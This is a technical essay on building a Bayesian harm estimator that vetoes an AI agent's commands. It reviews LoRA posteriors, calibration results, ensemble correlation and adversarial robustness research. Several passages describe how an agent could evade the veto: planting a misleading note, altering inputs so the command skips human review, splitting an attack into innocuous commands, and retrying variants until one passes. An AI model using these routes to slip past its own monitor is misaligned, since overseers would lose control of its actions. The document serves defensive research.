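The way to estimate harm that takes the least computation is to ask a language model whether a command will cause permanent data loss and read the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If these are 6% and 54%, the estimated probability of harm is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54), or 10%. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that large models are reasonably well calibrated after their initial training on text, but usually become overconfident after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A harm estimator probably needs fine-tuning, because it has to learn what its operator counts as harm.

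The operator can instead ask the model to state a percentage. This works even if the model's developer hides the word probabilities, but the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether events the model rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time.

A third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The model's reasoning can lead to a different possibility in each run, so the shared storage may come up in some runs and not others. But as with sampled networks, a small number of runs will usually miss a rare possibility.

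*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) describes stated percentages and repeated sampling as often effective, but notes that they capture only the uncertainty in a model's output, not in its weights. The same is true of word probabilities. All three methods use a single set of weights, so they can't show whether the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance or from chance.

The fourth way, a posterior over some of the weights, can separate the two. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) uses a standard formula for this:

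H[Y | x, D] = E[H[Y | x, θ]] + I(Y; θ | x, D)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when the chance is 50%. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each theory θ, and the second is the uncertainty from disagreement between theories. The deletion and the migration script both had a harm probability of about 27%. The deletion's total uncertainty is about 0.85 bits, of which 0.65 come from the disagreement between "test only" and "shared". The migration script's total is 0.84 bits, none of it from disagreement.

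### A posterior over added weights

Nobody can compute a good posterior over billions of weights, so researchers compute one over a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside some of the large ones. If W₀ is a frozen matrix and a is its input, the layer's output becomes

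W₀a + BAa

A frozen 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they add 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The full set of added matrices is called an adapter.

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an adapter trained in the usual way and fits a bell curve around its weights. Their adapter for Llama-2-7B had about 6 million weights, compared with the model's 7 billion. They approximate each layer's curvature by combining a matrix that describes the layer's inputs with another that describes how its outputs affect the answer. A version that treated the weights as independent needed less computation but gave no consistent benefit. They choose the width of the prior from the training data alone, which helps an operator who has too few recorded harms to set some aside for validation.

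Laplace-LoRA treats the model's output as a linear function of the adapter weights, so the bell curve over the weights becomes a bell curve over the log-odds of each answer. It then draws samples from that second curve and averages the resulting probabilities. Suppose the trained adapter puts a command's log-odds of harm at −4, a probability of 1.8%. If the posterior standard deviation of those log-odds is 2, the average probability is 6.8%. With a threshold of 5%, Laplace-LoRA would block a command that the ordinary adapter would allow.

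*BLoB* (2024) learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead of adding it afterwards. It applies mean-field variational inference to A, so each weight in A has a mean and a variance, while B has no uncertainty. ScalaBL, a 2025 method by Samplawski and others, treats only eight numbers per adapted matrix as uncertain when the rank is 8. Training-Free Bayesianization finds the largest amount of random noise it can add to a finished adapter's weights without noticeably worsening their fit to the training data.

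Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) generate each adapter matrix in *Bayesian-LoRA* from a random nine-by-nine matrix, and let its distribution take a more flexible shape than a bell curve. They report that training took 23% longer than with ordinary LoRA, and that predictions took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

These methods estimate uncertainty for very little of the model. In Llama-2-7B, Laplace-LoRA does so for about 0.09% of the weights, and BLoB for about half of the adapter. ScalaBL would treat 520 numbers as uncertain in a 32-layer model with 65 adapted matrices. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Bayesian LoRA methods don't maintain a posterior over all the original weights.

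This matters because the original weights hold most of what the model knows. At PocketOS, deleting the storage also deleted the backups. Suppose a model had learned from its original training text that backups survive such a deletion, and no fine-tuning example tested this. That belief would stay fixed in the original weights. Sampling different adapters might shift the estimate a little, but it wouldn't weigh the two possibilities against each other. The adapters in a credible set all modify the same model, so the guarantee holds only if one of the modified versions is right.

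### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Researchers usually test these methods on multiple-choice questions. The table below gives calibration errors for models trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then tested on either new questions from the same set or questions on school and university subjects. The results for Llama-2-7B come from Lin and colleagues, whose school and university figures average four subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. Those for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, come from Samplawski and colleagues, who average five: biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics.

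| Method | Llama-2-7B, familiar | Llama-2-7B, shifted | Qwen3-14B, familiar | Qwen3-14B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 9.8% | 35.5% | 4.6% | 20.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 18.2% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5% | 17.2% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
| BLoB | 3.8% | 19.2% | 2.5% | 17.1% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7% | 15.2% | not run | not run |
| ScalaBL | not run | not run | 1.8% | 12.8% |
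| Ensemble of ten adapters | not run | not run | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The shift reduced the ordinary adapter's accuracy from 78% to 42% on Llama-2-7B and from 95% to 73% on Qwen3-14B. Every Bayesian method reduced the calibration error on the shifted questions, but temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, did about as well on the smaller model and best on the larger one. BLoB's calibration error on the larger model rose from 2.5% to 17.1%, and reached 21.9% on physics alone. As in the earlier shift tests, good results on familiar questions did not predict this increase.

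The comparison on Llama-2-7B probably flatters the Bayesian methods. The ordinary adapter's results under distribution shift are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported for a model whose calibration error on familiar questions was 16.1%, not 9.8%, so they seem to come from a worse stopping point in training. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, replacing 10% of each label with an even spread over the answers, which by itself discourages extreme confidence. For a yes-or-no harm question, this would teach the estimator to give harmless actions a 5% probability of harm, which is too high for a threshold of 2% to be useful.

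Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect validation data and use temperature scaling. They found Bayesian methods most useful when the original model knows little about the task and there are few training examples. Both conditions may well apply to a harm estimator. On a two-choice commonsense test with 160 training examples, an ordinary adapter on Qwen3-14B had an average log-likelihood loss of 2.53, whereas assigning 50% to each answer would have given 0.69. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.62, BLoB to 0.71 and temperature scaling to 0.58. With 10,234 examples, all four methods had losses between 0.29 and 0.32.

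Temperature scaling had an advantage in that test because it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions. An operator with 160 recorded harms would have a much smaller set. Fitting the temperature, a single number, takes far fewer than 30,164 examples, but the operator would still have to take them from the 160.

Disagreement between sampled adapters can also help the operator choose which commands to have experts label. Samplawski and colleagues tested this by repeatedly adding ten new questions to a model's training data. For methods with a posterior, they chose the questions on which the samples disagreed most, and all of these methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log-likelihood than the ordinary adapter. Choosing what to label may be a better use for an adapter's posterior than setting the harm estimate directly.

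The sampling methods in that benchmark ran the whole model ten times for each prediction. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs, but its memory use grew quickly with the size of the model. Yang and colleagues had reported that it used only 1% to 5% more memory, but that figure was for fine-tuning.

### Uncertainty inside mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Researchers can therefore represent uncertainty in two other places, the experts and the router.

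*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the second layer of every expert. This covers far more of the original weights than an adapter does, including some that hold what the model learned before fine-tuning. The paper reports calibration errors of 2.5% to 11.5% on familiar questions for DeepSeek-MoE, which has 16 billion weights. But most of its baseline results for another model, Qwen1.5-MoE, are identical to those Yang and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B. For Qwen1.5-MoE, every method also has a slightly lower calibration error on shifted questions than on familiar ones, the opposite of what nearly every other study has found. These comparisons therefore can't support the idea, though it is worth testing again.

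*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) leaves the experts unchanged and treats the router's scores as uncertain. A small network outputs a bell curve over those scores for each piece of text. The program samples several sets of scores, averages the resulting probabilities and picks the experts with the highest averages. A faster version learns how random the choice should be for each input. On three families of models, Li and Wicker reduced calibration error by up to 94% and improved detection of unfamiliar inputs by 12% on one measure, while adding less than 1% to computation.

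That means it takes much less compute than running a model ten times. But the router's uncertainty is about which expert to use, not whether the experts are right. If every expert has learned that backups survive a deletion, choosing between them at random won't reveal the mistake. The method also doesn't assign posterior weights to rival explanations of a command's effects, which a credible-set rule would need.

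### Whether several models are independent witnesses

Five estimators improve on one only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found that their errors are correlated. The correlation was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing the members of an ensemble with more accurate ones may make them less independent.

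A veto is a yes-or-no decision, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and it isn't useful to measure how often they do. The operator should instead count how often both models miss the same harmful action. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will miss about 1%.

The next table compares that case with one where all five members miss the same 5% of harmful actions and each misses a further 5% independently. The numbers are invented.

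| Veto rule | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 10% | 10% |
| Block if at least three of five object | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Block if any of the five objects | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When members share half their errors, the majority rule misses about six times as many harmful actions, and the most cautious rule misses about 5,000 times as many. Adding members can't bring either rule's miss rate below 5%, and each new member would make the most cautious rule cause more false alarms.

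Averaging has the same limit. If the errors in n members' log-odds have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error, relative to one member's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Five independent members reduce the variance by 80%. Five members with a correlation of 0.6 reduce it by 32%, and no number of members with that correlation can reduce it by more than 40%.

Agreement among adapters that share a frozen model is likely to be especially weak evidence that they are right. In the Qwen3-14B tests, an ensemble of ten adapters had a much lower calibration error on shifted questions than a single adapter, but its accuracy was slightly lower (71% compared with 73%). The ensemble was better calibrated because it was less confident, not because combining the adapters corrected their mistakes.

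Disagreement between networks can also disappear while the uncertainty it is meant to measure remains. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow, and suggests that a large network may already act like an ensemble of smaller ones. Suppose each network averages 100 independent internal estimates of the harm from a deletion, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The networks' averages will then have a standard deviation of only three points, so five such networks would appear to agree even though the estimates inside each one vary widely.

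Kirsch showed the effect in ensembles of ensembles and found a similar collapse in wider networks, including large image models. Splitting a large network into diverse parts recovered some of the lost uncertainty. These experiments didn't include language models, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. It would do little harm to the averaging rule, since ensembles are built to be averaged. It is more dangerous for a veto that uses disagreement to decide when the agent should stop and check, because agreement between large models may be mistaken for knowledge.

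### Whether prediction from context is Bayesian

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. If an operator puts 50 past commands and their outcomes in the prompt, the model can use them to predict the outcome of the next command. Some researchers have proposed that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. If so, an ordinary language model would already be computing an approximate posterior predictive, averaging over theories that it never writes down.

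Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), tested this with a property that every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian predictor can't expect its own prediction to move in a particular direction. In symbols, with y for outcomes,

E[P(y_{n+2} = 1 | y_1, …, y_{n+1})] = P(y_{n+1} = 1 | y_1, …, y_n)

where the average on the left uses the predictor's own probabilities for the next outcome. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose a model gives the next migration a 20% chance of failing. It would raise this to 40% after a failure and lower it to 15% after a success. The average is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 20%, so the model passes. If it would instead say 50% after a failure and 20% after a success, the average is 26%. The model then expects its estimate to rise on average, and a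 Bayesian would already have raised it.

The test doesn't require knowing any true answers. The tester samples an outcome from the model's prediction, adds it to the prompt, has the model predict again, and checks whether the predictions drift over many such runs. Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations in three experiments. They also found that uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

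The credible-set proof assumes that every update follows Bayes' rule, so an operator can't claim its guarantee for a veto based on a model that only reads past outcomes in a prompt. The averaging rule depends less on this assumption, because a predictor can be well calibrated without being Bayesian.

A defender of the Bayesian view could answer that small violations rarely change a decision, or that the model is roughly Bayesian once we average its predictions over many random orders of the same examples. Averaging would remove the effect of order, but the model in the example could still drift from 20% to 26% in every order. Passing the test wouldn't be enough either, because a predictor with a terrible prior can pass it. The test also doesn't apply directly to an agent's log, because order matters there. Creating a backup before a deletion is very different from trying to create one afterwards.

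### Evidence from guard models

The existing tools most similar to a harm estimator are guard models, language models that label messages as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks, using both users' messages and other models' replies. The guards tended to be overconfident, and they were badly miscalibrated on jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around a model's safety rules. Their performance also depended on which model had written the reply, so an operator who switched to a different agent might have to recalibrate the guard.

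Temperature scaling improved the guards' calibration, as did contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. Contextual calibration usually gives the model an input with no content and treats the answer as bias. If a guard calls an empty message unsafe with probability 30%, the method divides out that bias, which raises a message rated at 50% to 70%. This assumes that a message with no content should be rated at 50%. For commands that rarely do harm, a neutral input should be rated near the base rate, perhaps 1%, so the operator would have to adjust for that as well.

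These benchmarks show that a model can be confidently wrong about whether a text breaks a policy, but they don't test whether it can predict an action's consequences. The PocketOS delete command contained nothing that a content filter would flag, and the harm depended on which systems used the storage.

Questions about future events would test prediction more directly, because a model can't have learned the answers in training. But a model that forecasts well could still estimate harm poorly. It would have to estimate harm within seconds, often using private facts about one company's systems, and, unlike with forecasting questions, someone may have written the input to get a harmful action approved.

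A harmful plan may also be spread over several commands. Suppose an agent attacks a software project by creating fake accounts and submitting malicious code. The estimator might readily classify the attack as harmful if given a full description. But the veto would check each command separately, and creating an account or submitting a patch could be harmless on its own. To block these commands, the estimator would have to infer that they were parts of an attack.

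## Checking inputs built to mislead the estimator

An agent, or a person trying to misuse one, may write an input specifically so that the harm estimator gets it wrong. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered for this purpose, usually so slightly that a human reader would not change their judgement. Researchers limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, ε. For images, ε is normally the most that any one pixel may change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a budget of 0.1 allows every pixel to become up to a tenth of the scale lighter or darker. What matters to a veto is the lowest estimate the budget allows:

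min P(H = 1 | x′, D) over all x′ within ε of x

where x is the original input. If this minimum is above the threshold, no permitted change will get the action approved.

An attacker can also lower the uncertainty without changing the harm estimate. Suppose a veto blocks actions whose average estimated chance of harm is above 10%, and sends a command to a human whenever its sampled networks disagree. Nine of ten networks give a deletion a 1% chance of harm, and the tenth gives it 71%. The average is 8%, so the veto doesn't block the command, but the disagreement sends it to a human. If an attacker altered the input so that all ten networks gave 8%, the average would stay the same and the command would run without human review.

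### Why averaging might protect a Bayesian network

Many attacks follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input worsens the prediction fastest. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that averaging over the posterior removes this gradient. Real data fill a thin slice of all possible inputs, since most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything. Networks that perfectly fit the data agree on this slice but can behave very differently just off it, and the data give no reason to prefer one to another.

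Suppose a log field was always 0 in training, and two equally probable networks both give a deletion a 95% probability of harm. Slightly increasing the field lowers the first network's log-odds of harm by 0.4 and raises the second's by 0.4. An attacker who had to fool only the first network would increase the field. When the two networks' predictions are averaged, the slopes cancel, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient whether to increase or decrease the field.

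The 2020 paper showed that every perfectly trained network has a counterpart with the opposite slope. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, went on to prove the cancellation itself. For directions that lead off the slice,

E[∇f(x, θ)] = 0

where f is the network's output and the average runs over the posterior on the weights θ. The proof needs infinitely wide networks, independent bell-curve priors, the true posterior, and data that lie on a flat slice. Slopes along the slice disappear only if the network is already accurate there, which takes ample data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold roughly when these conditions roughly hold, but the 2020 paper concedes that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the ideal one.

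The theorem also doesn't bound the effect of a larger step, because it concerns only the slope at the starting point. If the attacker increases the log field by 15 times as much, the log-odds of the two networks above move by 6 in opposite directions. The first network's estimate falls to about 4.5% and the second's rises to almost 100%, so the average drops from 95% to about 52%.

The first experiments looked very good. Carbone and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample a network with about 1.8 million weights, trained on handwritten digits, and attacked 500 images with a budget of 0.1. Under the stronger of two attacks, the network still classified 97% of the images correctly. In the follow-up, Bortolussi and colleagues tested a smaller network with the same budget. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 86% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, from 97% to 51% with variational inference, and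 from 98% to 33% with ordinary training. An attack that needs no access to gradients was also much less effective against the Bayesian networks, but it estimates those gradients from the outputs, so it may fail for the same reason as the gradient-based attacks.

In the 2020 results, random noise of the same size as the deliberate attack reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network to 85%, a larger drop than the attack caused. The same happened in three of the four combinations of dataset and method. The researchers read this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, but it should have caused concern because it could equally mean that the attack was not working.

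### What happened when the attacks worked

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found several faults. It averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of their averaged prediction. It also converted outputs to probabilities twice, and very large internal values caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. After these faults were corrected, the attack cut the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network from 96% to 2%, and of mean-field variational inference from 97% to 0.1%. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that the theorem explains anything about networks of this size, but not the theorem itself. The figures they corrected are from 2020. The 2022 paper reports different figures, but it also averages the gradients of separate networks, so it probably overstates robustness too.

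Feng and colleagues found similar problems in other studies. In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that the epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout could reveal altered photographs of cats and dogs. Among other errors, their code cropped some of the test images incorrectly, and after Feng and colleagues fixed it, detection was no better than random. The original evaluation of a 2021 defence by Zhang and others used an attack on one randomly chosen network instead of the average. At an attack budget of 0.3, the defence's accuracy was 3.6% in that evaluation and 0.04% in the corrected one.

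Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on three tasks, giving the attacker full knowledge of the networks. The first was ordinary classification, and the second was detecting altered images. For the second, they mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, had the network reject the ones it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejected the clean images first 12.5%. The third task, semantic shift detection, used the same score, but the images to reject were pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. The attacker altered only the clothing images, to make the network more certain about them.

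The table shows the results for digits with a budget of 0.3. Function-space variational inference, a recent method, fits a distribution to the network's outputs instead of to its weights.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Detecting altered digits | Detecting clothing, before | Detecting clothing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
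| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| Single ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | not run | not run | not run |

The generous budget of 0.3 doesn't explain the result, because Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between Bayesian and ordinary networks with smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5% for both the three approximate methods and an ordinary network.

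The detection results are more mixed than the paper's summary, in which every method fails. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% on altered digits, which is better than chance, and it beat the approximations on both detection tasks. On clothing images altered with a budget of 0.1, it scored 41.3%, which is worse than chance but well above the other methods' 24% to 29%. A more exact posterior therefore seems to make the uncertainty estimates slightly more robust to altered inputs, but not the predictions. It is unknown whether this holds for larger networks, because the one sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had only about 100,000 weights.

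The two failures also tend to occur together. The table's scores for altered digits come from an attack on both the prediction and the uncertainty, but an attack on the prediction alone damaged detection almost as much, and slightly more for dropout. If a veto sends uncertain commands to a human, an attack that lowers the harm estimate may also lower the uncertainty and keep the command from reaching the human.

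These results don't contradict the credible-set bound, which holds for every action the agent proposes, including one worded to deceive. The bound relies on a single true theory whose estimate for the action is still correct, while Feng and colleagues attacked the average of the sampled networks. To defeat a credible-set rule, one altered input has to lower the estimate of every theory in the set that predicts harm. That is harder than lowering an average, but it helps only if the set contains a theory that is right about the altered input.

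The errors show what to check in a claim of robustness. An attack should do more damage than random noise, and accuracy should collapse as the attack's budget grows. If accuracy never collapses, the test is probably broken. The strength of the attack also matters, because a weaker, single-step attack gave detection scores of 75% to 89% on digits, which would have looked reassuring.

Newer tests have not restored the original claim. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests its defence against attacks that include a version of Feng and colleagues' combined attack. The defence trains Bayesian networks with a model of how an attacker might change the inputs. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) indicates that the choice of prior matters. On a small breast cancer dataset, networks with the usual bell-curve prior had the highest proportion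 of unsafe outcomes of the priors compared. But the test used only the single-step attack, so the advantage of the other priors may not hold against a stronger one.

### Amortised posteriors

An attacker can also mislead a network that outputs posterior probabilities directly, by altering the observation it reads. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) tested this in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*. For each of several problems, they trained such networks on 100,000 simulations and altered 10,000 new observations. On all but a simple linear problem, the alterations moved the estimated posterior several orders of magnitude further, measured by KL divergence, than random noise of the same size did. The resulting posteriors concentrated on the wrong parameter values and had poor coverage.

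A small change to the data normally changes the true posterior only slightly, so the error came mainly from the networks. Simulations from the altered posteriors matched neither the original observation nor the altered one. The researchers saw the same thing in a model of three crab nerve cells with 31 unknown parameters.

This suggests a check suited to a veto: whether the theories an estimator rates as most probable can reproduce the log it was just given. If they can't, the operator should distrust its posterior. Gloeckler and colleagues cite work in astrophysics that goes further and uses the likelihood to find and correct poor posteriors. Both checks need a simulator or a likelihood for each theory.

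Averaging several amortised networks barely improved robustness, even though different networks had different weaknesses. Adding noise to the training data barely helped either. Carbone and colleagues also expected little from ensembles whose members each train on a different random sample of the data. Such members differ mostly in how they treat familiar inputs, whereas an attack makes the input unfamiliar.

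Gloeckler and colleagues got better results by penalising posteriors that change too quickly with the data. If q(x) is the estimated posterior for an observation x and δ is a small change, then

KL(q(x) ‖ q(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the posterior is to each part of the observation. The training penalty is proportional to the sum of F's diagonal entries. It reduced the effect of attacks about as much as training on altered examples did, with much less computation, though training still took four times as long as usual. The posteriors became broader and often still covered the true values under strong attacks.

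For a veto, a posterior that is too broad is safer than one that is too narrow, because it is more likely to keep a dangerous theory in the credible set. But it also updates more slowly on untampered evidence, which causes more false alarms, and the penalty distorts the posterior even with unlimited training data. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) offers a method without this trade-off, but it is designed to correct for differences between a simulator and reality, not for deliberate changes to the inputs.

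### Certificates and robust training

An estimator can withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one. A robustness certificate rules out such failures for input changes within a stated limit, because it proves that none of those changes alters the answer.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the posterior probability that a sampled network is vulnerable. They draw a network, use an existing verification program to decide whether any input in a chosen set changes its answer, and repeat. To get within θ of the true probability, with a chance of at most γ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

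n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. For an error of five percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 738 networks, and for one point it is 18,445. Their method stops earlier when nearly all the networks give the same result, but each draw still requires a slow verification. They applied it to digits and to two classes of traffic sign.

The result describes each network separately. Each might be vulnerable to a different input while their average is robust to all of those inputs, so an operator who averages the networks needs a certificate for the average. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) replaced the statistical estimate with a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a network is safe, and *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) tightened such bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*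 (2023) added bounds on the averaged decision and on uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, which cover both failures that matter to a veto.

A certificate is of little use if the network can't earn one. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, therefore changed the likelihood, so that the posterior favours networks that are hard to mislead. Their robust likelihood for an example is

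λ × P(right answer | x) + (1 − λ) × (lowest P(right answer | x′) for x′ within ε of x)

with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so they follow the range of possible values through each layer, which gives a figure that the true minimum can't be below. Suppose a network gives the right answer 90% on the original image and provably at least 30% on any altered one. Its robust likelihood is then at least 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 45%.

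With the standard likelihood, none of the digits could be certified at a budget of 0.1. Training on altered images let networks resist about 80% of attacks, but the certified share was still zero. The robust likelihood raised that share to as much as 75%. On CIFAR-10, up to 50% of images could be certified with the robust likelihood at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the budget Feng and colleagues used. The ordinary accuracy of those networks was only about 60%. Robust training also usually made the networks less certain about unfamiliar images.

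Feng and colleagues object that defences of this kind depart from proper Bayesian inference and are tested on accuracy but not on uncertainty. The first objection matters for a veto because these defences weight theories partly by how stable their answers are, not only by the evidence, while the guarantees for the veto rules assumed an ordinary posterior.

Network size is the more immediate obstacle. The digit network that Wicker and colleagues certified had one hidden layer of 512 units and about 400,000 weights, and the CIFAR-10 network had four layers, two of them convolutional. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 17,000 times as large as the digit network.

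### From pixels to commands

The evidence from images shows that a posterior over weights doesn't by itself make a network resistant to deception, which removes a reason for optimism about text. Consistent with this, the guard models described earlier were badly miscalibrated on messages written to get around safety rules. The specific numbers from images don't carry over to text. An attacker who knows every weight is also a worst case, though an agent built on the same base model as the estimator might come close.

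Certificates are harder to transfer because commands have no natural ε. Changing "test" to "prod" alters four characters and can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one, while rewriting a long comment may not change the command's effect at all. If ε were measured in characters, it would allow the change to "prod" but not the rewritten comment. Robust training with that ε would be harmful because it would teach the estimator to rate both deletions the same.

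The operator could instead specify a set of commands with the same effect. Cardelli and colleagues require only that the set be bounded, so a finite list would do. If the list is short, the veto can run the estimator on every version and use the highest estimate. But a script with 20 places that each allow five equivalent spellings has about 95 trillion versions. It is more practical to reduce the variety of inputs before the estimator receives them, by converting each command to a standard form and removing comments. Gloeckler and colleagues similarly note that experts often summarise scientific data in ways designed to resist particular disturbances. Anthropic's practice of withholding the agent's explanations from its veto also reduces the variety of inputs.

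Some text can't be removed, because it is evidence. After a night of steady writes, the estimated harm from the deletion was 27%. Suppose the estimator then finds a note saying that the storage is for tests only, and that an honest note like this would appear with 90% probability under the "test only" theory and 5% under the "shared" theory. Bayes' rule cuts the estimated harm to 3%, so a veto with a 10% threshold allows the deletion. If the agent planted the note, even an exact posterior is wrong, because it is computed from theories in which every note is honest.

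The estimator should therefore include theories about who wrote the evidence. If it allows a 30% chance that someone would have planted the note whatever the storage was for, the probability of finding the note is 93% under "test only" and 33.5% under "shared". The estimated harm is then 12.7%, and the veto blocks the deletion. This allowance also makes honest notes less persuasive, so some harmless deletions will have to wait until the agent can ask the hosting company.

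## When the agent selects actions that pass the veto

An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes the veto tends to settle on one whose harm the estimator has underestimated, even if nobody has written anything misleading.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose analysts estimate the value of several projects without bias, and a firm chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, that project will be worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. With three projects of equal value, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30, it is too high by about 2 standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject.

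The effect is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their original paper, put the average overestimate at 0.54 for three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. Likewise, an agent looking for a low harm estimate will often find an action that really is safer, but the danger arises when none of its options is safe.

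Suppose an agent can write a deletion in 100 ways, all of them harmful, and the estimator misses each one independently 1% of the time. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A tester who tried the estimator on randomly chosen commands would correctly report a miss rate of 1%.

Selecting the variant with the lowest estimated harm also tends to select an estimate that is too low. Suppose each of the 100 variants has a true harm probability of 10%, which is a log-odds of −2.2, and the errors in the estimated log-odds are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 100 such errors averages −2.5, so the lowest estimate averages about −4.7, which corresponds to a harm probability of 0.9%. A veto with a threshold of 2% would usually allow that variant.

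An agent may instead run the first variant that passes. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that people also overvalue options they accept because the estimate exceeds a threshold. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the error. Suppose a variant's true harm probability is 10%, which is one standard deviation above a veto threshold of about 4%. It passes about one time in six, and when it does, the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so its estimate is typically about 2.4%.

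Smith and Winkler's remedy is to state in advance how much the true values are likely to vary and how large the errors are, then use Bayes' rule to move each estimate towards the average. If the true log-odds vary as much as the errors do, each estimate moves halfway, and 0.9% becomes about 3%. If the variants are all equally harmful, every estimate returns to 10%. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected estimates still depend on a prior that may be wrong.

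An exact posterior already corrects for the agent's selection of actions. It takes account of everything the estimator knows, so choosing among its outputs doesn't bias them on average over the prior. The exception is when the agent knows something the estimator doesn't, because its choice is then further evidence. With an approximate posterior, the agent's search favours the actions whose harm the posterior most underestimates. The credible-set guarantee covers every action at once, so selection can't invalidate it, but it also assumes an exact posterior.

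### Correlated errors

Variants of one deletion are similar, so the estimator's errors on them are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the probability that at least one of the 100 variants passes from 63% to about 23%, and typically raises the lowest estimate from 0.9% to 1.9%. With perfect correlation, the variants all pass in the one case in 100 where the estimator is wrong and are all vetoed otherwise, so trying more than one doesn't help the agent.

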